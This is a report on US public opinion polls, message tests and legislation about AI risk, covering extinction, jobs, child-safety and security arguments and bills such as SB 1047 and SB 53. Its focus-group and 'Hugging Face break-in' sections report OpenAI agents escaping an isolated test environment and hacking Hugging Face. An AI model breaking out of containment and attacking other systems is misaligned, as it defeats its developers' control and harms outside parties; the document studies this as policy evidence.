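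## What do polls and message tests show about extinction, jobs, present harms and security as arguments on AI?

Most Americans say they worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, and large majorities want safety rules for it. But very few count AI among the issues that matter most to them. In the closest thing to a direct comparison of the arguments, people found messages about jobs and children most compelling and messages about extinction least compelling. No published study seems to have compared how the arguments affect support for the same bill, so it's unclear which would help one.

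The alternatives to a catastrophe argument also differ. Advocates of climate laws promised new jobs and cleaner air, while advocates of AI laws mostly warn about other harms, such as lost jobs, chatbots that endanger children, and terrorists or foreign rivals who use AI as a weapon.

### How many people fear a catastrophe

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same month that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported on a September Politico poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% were almost certain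 that it could, and 22% saw little or no risk.

The timing may have raised these numbers. That month, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American companies to slow down together. In the Politico poll, only 26% of respondents thought AI leaders issued such warnings as a marketing stunt.

When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A warning about terrorists using AI to build a weapon may therefore worry more people than a warning about rogue AI, though both are catastrophe arguments.

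Voters also seem to see existential risks from AI roughly as Weitzman described climate risk, as a small chance of an enormous loss. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms. Both groups rated existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, as less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging.

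Other concerns are about as widespread. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covered an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same of protecting workers. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

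More people want to slow AI down than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A much larger share, 86%, favoured independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

### Agreement and priority

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two. That leaves

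27% − 25% = 2%

who thought extinction was likely and made AI a top issue. The other 4% who ranked AI that highly didn't say extinction was likely, so roughly two-thirds of the voters who cared most about AI presumably had other reasons. The numbers are small and rounded, but fear of extinction evidently isn't enough to make AI a priority.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll was for a new group launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had targeted in his failed run for Congress in New York. His group would presumably have preferred to find that voters cared more about AI, which makes the result easier to believe.

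How much voters prioritize an issue matters because a legislator loses votes only from people who would switch over it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards and 9% opposed them. If 2% of the supporters and 20% of the opponents would change their vote over the standards, a legislator would lose 1.7% of voters by voting against them (0.86 × 0.02) and 1.8% by voting for them (0.09 × 0.20). Supporting the standards would then bring no electoral advantage, despite the large majority in favor. Majority support also didn't get a broad carbon tax through Congress.

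Priorities can change quickly, though. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, compared the politics of AI to the politics of abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Voters in his AI poll already seemed to respond to what they could see. They opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

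### How wording and sponsors change the numbers

Between about a fifth and almost two-thirds of Americans support stopping AI development, depending on the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organised an open letter calling for a pause, got one of the highest figures. The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, got both a high and a low figure from the same 1,007 likely voters in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

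| Poll | What people responded to | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause, or continuing because of AI's benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stopping until someone can evaluate safety, as one of four options | 30% |
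| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful systems or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The wording of the question matters a lot, although the polls' dates and samples also differ. Most people chose a ban when the only alternative was no regulation, but 66% chose mandatory standards when they had that option.

The AI Policy Institute showed this more precisely with a question about banning a local data centre. Support for the identically worded ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was one with safeguards. Many people who support a ban in a poll may therefore just be objecting to the lack of rules, and a legislator could win them over by offering moderate rules.

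Questions that ask people to agree with a statement tend to show higher support, because some people agree with almost anything reasonable. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they could show how to control it. That condition also makes the statement easier to accept. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a lower figure from a poll by the firm Bryson Gillette, in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

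Sponsors can also word questions in ways that favor one answer. The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance" to develop nuclear weapons or blackmail users. Only 63% said yes, which is a little surprising given that wording.

Polls by universities, not just those by advocacy groups, also find majority support for regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. When the AI Policy Institute asked people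 to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, 78% chose standards and 8% chose no regulation. This margin is probably wider than the one in the Rutgers poll partly because "no regulation" sounds worse than "minimal regulation to promote innovation".

Party differences depend on the question too. The AI Policy Institute found gaps of only two to six points on its main safety questions. But in the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and 58% and 44%, respectively, wanted a pause.

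### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

Some critics argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. If so, advocates would have to choose between warning about extinction and warning about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

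Participants saw five headlines about extinction and other existential risks, five about present harms, or five about AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes.

The extinction headlines made people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

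Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment, it rose slightly after the extinction headlines. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after the correction. This is the study's best evidence that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, but the third and largest experiment found no such drop.

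So extinction warnings probably don't make the public care less about present harms. The experiments are weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and could spend it on a bill about catastrophic risk instead of one about deepfakes. Critics who worry about distraction may be thinking mostly of legislators, journalists and funders.

The study is less encouraging for advocates relying on extinction alone. Whether or not they saw the headlines, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They also rated the impact of the two about equally, unlike the voters in the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. A catastrophe argument depends on people seeing extinction as far worse than ordinary harm. But a ten-point scale may be too narrow to show that difference, because someone who gives deepfakes an eight can give extinction only two points more.

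Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants whether they supported AI policies and a petition on responsible AI development, but the article reports only beliefs about risk. A stronger belief in catastrophe may not increase support for a law, just as Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' video about climate damage did little to increase support for climate policy.

### Which messages people find most compelling

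*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared extinction directly with other themes. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

In October 2025, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

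| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest; strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often worst than best, but did well with people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low, mainly because of one message about an AI therapist |
| Extinction | Lowest average score |

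Extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups, though it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to engage with a danger they have never experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the survey wasn't designed to test them.

The ranking also doesn't measure how much each message would raise support. Suppose a jobs message would raise support for a bill by five points and an extinction message by four. If people could tell which was stronger, the jobs message would win every comparison, and the extinction message would look useless even though it was nearly as effective. People may also be poor judges of what persuades them.

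A jobs message may not lead to political action either. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. But in a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, 47% of voters weren't worried at all about losing their own job to AI within two years, and 27% were fairly or very worried (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*).

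A message about jobs may not build support for every kind of AI law. Someone who fears unemployment has an obvious reason to support making employers report layoffs caused by AI, as 76% of voters did in that survey. It's less obvious why they would support testing AI models for their ability to help make biological weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for broader safety measures, but their survey doesn't show that it would.

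They also discuss an apparent counterexample to their argument, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which depicted nuclear war and did affect public opinion. They explain that nuclear destruction wasn't abstract to viewers, because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, extinction warnings about AI might work better after people have seen an AI system do something alarming.

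Focus groups from the summer of 2026 support this idea. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests in which people reacted to messages about AI as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By the second round, details had emerged of how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When the script told that story instead, both liberals and conservatives found catastrophic risk much more plausible. Most hadn't heard about the incident before.

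The most successful script started with present problems, such as job losses and harm to children, then described the Hugging Face incident, and then turned to future catastrophes and the case for regulation. This suggests that present harms and catastrophe can be parts of one argument rather than competing ones. But Engagious, the firm that ran the test, didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, which also differed in other ways. The firm doesn't name a client for this work.

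In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies, including federal testing and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. If that pattern holds more widely, advocates may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction in order to win support for a safety law. Conservatives also preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general.

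A longer explanation might persuade people more than a headline or slogan. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a March 2026 Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, then answered questions and counterarguments from Kestin and the audience. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The estimates assumed that companies would develop AI largely without outside interference.

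Estimates changed most among people new to the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. But the roughly 180 people who attended did so by choice, only half of them are in the results, and there was no control group. They were also more worried than the public to begin with. Beforehand, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023. The survey didn't ask about any policy.

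### Two security arguments that pull in opposite directions

A security argument can mean that AI could help terrorists or hostile governments, which supports safety testing and export controls. It can also mean that the United States must build better AI before China does, which supports fewer rules. Advocates of a safety law who talk about security may inadvertently strengthen the argument for fewer rules.

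So far, voters seem to find the argument for racing China fairly weak. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Many Americans still care about the competition. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of Americans think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% think it not too important or not important at all. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters want both safety and an American lead, but choose safety when they have to pick.

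Security appeals more to Republicans than to Democrats. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls on AI exports, the widest party gap in the study. But requiring national security tests for the most capable models got 59% support overall, the lowest of eight questions about federal oversight. Those questions described different policies, so we can't tell whether the word "security" made any difference.

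Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that American rules wouldn't bind China, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Such an agreement might answer their objection better than another warning about AI.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps people who think AI is dangerous want their own country to have it before an enemy does. The finding is a correlation, and people who call AI risky may just mean that it is powerful. But it suggests that fear of AI doesn't necessarily lead to support for restraint.

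### Testing policies instead of arguments

Some of the best experiments on AI regulation vary what a law would do rather than the reason given for it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between two proposals at a time, which differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally.

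Proposals that aimed at safety won about 56% of the time and those that aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. A proposal's aim mattered roughly four times as much as who was in charge or whether the rules were international. The preference for safety was about as strong for AI in workplaces as in policing or war. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small in China to rule out chance.

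Political ideology made no difference to these preferences, but people with more education, higher incomes and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly. Many legislators come from this group, so they may be less receptive to safety arguments than the voters in these polls.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky also had a stronger preference for safety. This fits the idea that warnings build support for safety laws, but the researchers didn't test it by giving warnings to a randomly chosen group.

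Toscano and Stone asked people whether they would be more or less likely to vote for a local candidate who held one of three positions on AI, with the candidate's party (Democrat or Republican) and position assigned at random. Candidates of both parties gained from supporting liability for AI companies whose products harm children. Supporting limits on state AI laws was less popular, especially in the six states the survey focused on. The Institute for Family Studies had already campaigned against such limits. Toscano and Stone also advise caution about what people say would change their vote.

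The same survey comes close to comparing different harms as reasons for one policy. It asked whether AI companies should face major fines or penalties in five situations.

| What the AI did | Voters who support major penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
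| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Support was almost the same whether the question described harm to a child or either of two possible catastrophes. Extinction warnings may do badly in message tests because people doubt that the event will happen, and this question avoided that doubt by asking them to imagine that it already had. A law that penalises companies after a disaster avoids it too, but supporters of a law that requires safety tests beforehand still have to persuade people that the risk is real enough to justify the cost.

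### What nobody has tested

None of these studies randomly assigned people different arguments for the same AI bill and compared their support for it. Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages but didn't tie them to a bill, Lundgren and Tallberg compared policies but didn't vary the arguments for them, and Hoes and Gilardi's article reports effects on beliefs rather than on support for a bill. Campaigns and companies may have run such a test privately.

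The experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Everyone would read about the same bill, such as one requiring independent safety tests before a company releases a powerful model. Four groups would each read one argument for it, about extinction, jobs, children or security, and a fifth would read no argument. Comparing any two groups with a margin of error of about three points would require around 2,100 people per group, or about 10,700 in total, almost exactly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

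Message tests should measure more than support for the bill. If 86% of people already support independent safety standards, even a perfect message can add only 14 points. It would be more useful to learn which supporters still back the bill after hearing that it could eliminate jobs or help China, and which argument makes them care enough to change their vote. As with climate messages, a test that shows people a single paragraph without an opponent's reply can't measure either.

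## Which AI measures have passed, and on what arguments?

Some American laws on catastrophic AI risk have passed, but they require fairly little of companies. In 2025, California and New York enacted safety laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Stricter bills have mostly failed, including one about protecting children, so a bill's requirements seem to have mattered more than the argument for it.

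| Measure | Main argument | Instrument | Who bears the cost | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophic harm | Safety protocols, shutdown ability, audits, liability | Large AI developers, cloud companies | Vetoed, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Published safety plans, incident reports | Large AI developers | Signed, 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm | Published safety plans, incident reports | Large AI developers | Signed in weakened form, 2025 |
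| California SB 243 | Children and suicide | Safety rules for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies | Signed, 2025 |
| California AB 1064 | Children's safety | Near-ban on many companion chatbots for children | Chatbot companies | Vetoed, 2025 |
| Take It Down Act | Victims of intimate images | Criminal ban, fast removal | Offenders, online platforms | Signed, 2025 |
| Chip export controls | National security | Export licences | Chipmakers, foreign buyers | In force since 2022, with changes |
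| Great American AI Act draft | Catastrophic risk, jobs, innovation | Published safety plans, fines, preemption of state laws | Large AI developers | Not passed |
| Senate safety draft | Catastrophic risk | Duty of care, power to block releases | Large AI developers | Stalled |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Household electricity bills | Pricing standard that states must consider | Data centres, if states adopt it | Passed the House, 2026 |
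| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Danger from superintelligent AI | Ban and pause | Advanced AI developers | Introduced, 2026 |

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first on 29 September 2024 and signed the second exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
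| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| Main duty | Take safety precautions, including being able to shut a model down | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Oversight | A new state board | Incident reports to the state's emergency office |
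| Legal exposure | Liability if a model caused harm or an imminent threat | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the reporting rules |

OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047 (Gluck 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber 2024). The Assembly still passed it by 41 votes to 9 (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

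In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he did not reject the catastrophe argument. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 did not address that objection, since it kept the same computing threshold and put most of its duties on even fewer companies. It differed from SB 1047 mainly in what it required companies to do.

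Legislators weakened SB 53 further before it passed, including by dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The main duties cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that minimum. These companies must explain how they handle catastrophic risk and then follow their stated plans, but the bill sets no standard for how safe a model must be.

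Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups supported SB 53. Several business associations still opposed it or wanted more amendments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called the law a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

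The text of SB 53 itself, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophic risks. That counts against the simple claim that legislators won't pass a law about catastrophe. But SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and an airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. A legislator could vote for SB 53 without believing in anything close to human extinction, or in the unlimited losses of Weitzman's theorem.

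Co-benefits can't explain the different results either, because both bills proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of harms such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to remove the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final law is close to SB 53, but companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days.

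### Two bills about children

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom acted on two bills about children and companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. He signed SB 243, which requires companies to have a plan for users who mention suicide and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or other dangerous behavior. Newsom said the bill might end up banning children from using such products altogether.

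| | Lighter duties | Stricter duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic risk** | SB 53: signed | SB 1047: vetoed |
| **Children's safety** | SB 243: signed | AB 1064: vetoed |

These bills allow roughly the comparison that the climate cases never did, because each argument was made for both a mild bill and a strict one. Newsom signed the mild bills and vetoed the strict ones, whichever danger they addressed. He vetoed AB 1064, a strict child-safety bill, even though child safety did well in message tests and extinction did badly.

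Four decisions by one governor can't settle the question, though. Newsom had convened the working group whose recommendations became SB 53, so he had a stake in that bill that he didn't have in SB 1047. AI had also advanced in the year between them. The effect of strictness is hard to separate from that of company support, since SB 53's lighter duties helped win Anthropic's support. The reasoning may also be circular, because a bill is judged mild partly by whether companies accept it.

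### Strict rules that did pass

The federal Take It Down Act is a strict law that passed easily. It criminalises publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it the next month. Its heaviest penalties fall on offenders, who have no lobby, and large platforms such as Meta supported it. Sympathy for victims surely helped the law pass, but few organised groups stood to lose much from it.

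Export controls on advanced chips are harder to explain that way, because they cost Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, sales in China. The Commerce Department introduced them in 2022 on national security grounds, and could do so by regulation, without a vote in Congress.

The security argument didn't keep the controls in place. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

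In October 2026, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Within three weeks, Commerce had tightened its rules, and members of both parties were pushing for stricter controls in the annual defence bill. The scandal gave politicians a new reason to act on the case for keeping advanced chips from China's military, which had not changed since the year before.

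### The Hugging Face break-in

A security breach may also have done more than any message to put AI safety before Congress in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot".

The break-in gave advocates a real example of AI systems getting out of their developer's control, which they previously had to ask people to imagine. Hearing about it swayed conservatives in Engagious' focus groups, but few participants already knew of it, so it can't have changed many voters' minds directly. It probably had more effect on people who follow AI closely, such as legislators, journalists and the companies' staff.

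Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed his call. Nobody can say how much of this the break-in caused, because AI was also advancing quickly and the companies had information that the public did not.

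California's new law, SB 53, might not have required a report of the break-in. Under the law, loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to produce it. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents in July met those conditions. An earlier version of the bill defined some reportable incidents more broadly, but legislators narrowed those definitions to cases of actual harm.

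### 417 votes for a bill about electricity

By mid-September, members of Congress wanted to show voters that they were acting on AI. On 16 September, which was expected to be its last day in Washington before the midterm elections, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3. Its sponsor, Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, said that AI's growth must not come "on the back of Americans working hard to pay their electric bills" (ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026)).

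The bill directs state regulators to consider making data centres pay for the power plants and transmission lines they need, but it can't force states to adopt the idea. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing (Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). It does nothing about AI safety, but Gold (2026), in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs*, reported that some House Republicans pointed to it when asked what they planned to do about AI.

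In the same weeks, bipartisan Senate talks on a safety bill were going badly. The two bills differed in what they would do as well as in the arguments for them. The House bill asked states to consider a rule, whereas the Senate draft would have let the government stop a company from releasing its main product. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that Congress will act on household costs but not on catastrophe. The comparison between carbon taxes and the Inflation Reduction Act has the same problem. A fairer match for the House bill is the executive order that Trump signed in June, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The order imposed about as little as the House bill, and it went ahead on security grounds.

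### What the senators disagreed about

Senate majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, led the talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would have created a duty of care, requiring developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the government could block a model's release and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

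The main dispute was over who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Republicans generally wanted industry to have a leading role. The senators also hadn't settled how much power the government should have to block a release. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled, and Cruz said his committee could not take up a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

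Cruz and Klobuchar had also sponsored the Take It Down Act, so they could work together on AI when they agreed on the remedy. Both accepted catastrophic risk as a reason for the new bill, and Cruz had written publicly about biological and nuclear threats. An argument about jobs wouldn't have helped them decide who should run the tests. However, work on child safety did compete for their time. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation.

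The catastrophe argument was a bigger obstacle outside the talks. Trump called the issue a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Johnson also said that companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). A different argument might have avoided the objection that the danger was exaggerated, but not the objections about self-regulation and China.

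Members had other bills to choose from. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. A bipartisan House bill would have required a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The Republican senator John Kennedy proposed a kill switch that companies would control. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he said a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms. Both kill-switch bills addressed the same danger, but Kennedy evidently thought that leaving the government out would make his easier to pass.

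### State laws as the price of a federal one

Preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws, divided supporters of AI regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and even Cruz, its main sponsor, voted with the majority.

The idea returned in June 2026 in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft used much of SB 53's approach, including its $500 million revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk, but set fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", in the words of a document from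 Trahan's office quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

AI safety groups were among the first to object to the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the loss of state powers a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it for the same reason. Like the environmental groups that refused to support Washington's 2016 carbon tax, these groups already accepted the main argument but disliked other terms of the proposal.

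Their resistance also shows a drawback of passing a mild law first. SB 53 gave Congress a template that some large developers could accept, and a federal version could stop states from passing stricter laws. Supporters of preemption do have a reasonable point, since a developer can't easily train one model to meet 50 different sets of rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, so a deal may be possible if the standard is strong.

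At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not passed so far. Because it has both the clearest catastrophe argument and the strictest instrument of any measure in the table, we can't tell whether the argument or the instrument is holding it back.

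### Money and the midterms

Companies and investors spent heavily to influence who would write these laws. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

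The threat of spending may have mattered as much as the spending. According to a Politico report quoted in *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026), strategists in three of the most competitive House races privately advised Democrats to avoid talking about AI regulation, for fear that technology groups would spend against them. If candidates follow this advice, a company can discourage support for a popular bill without buying many advertisements.

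Not everyone followed it. By late October, a Democratic group was spending $4 million on advertisements against four Republicans who had voted for the budget bill with the moratorium on state laws (Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*). The group's polls had found voters more concerned about blocking state regulation than about data centres. *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that technology press releases from Democrats who might run for president in 2028 concentrated on data centres and phone bans in schools. Politicians with national ambitions seem to prefer arguments about things voters can already see.

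Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. That suggests AI was more than a minor concern, but the question combined fear of AI with anger about electricity bills. The size of the national victory also makes it hard to know whether the advertisements about state laws made any difference.

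### When companies ask for regulation

After the election, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a much stricter law than SB 53. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

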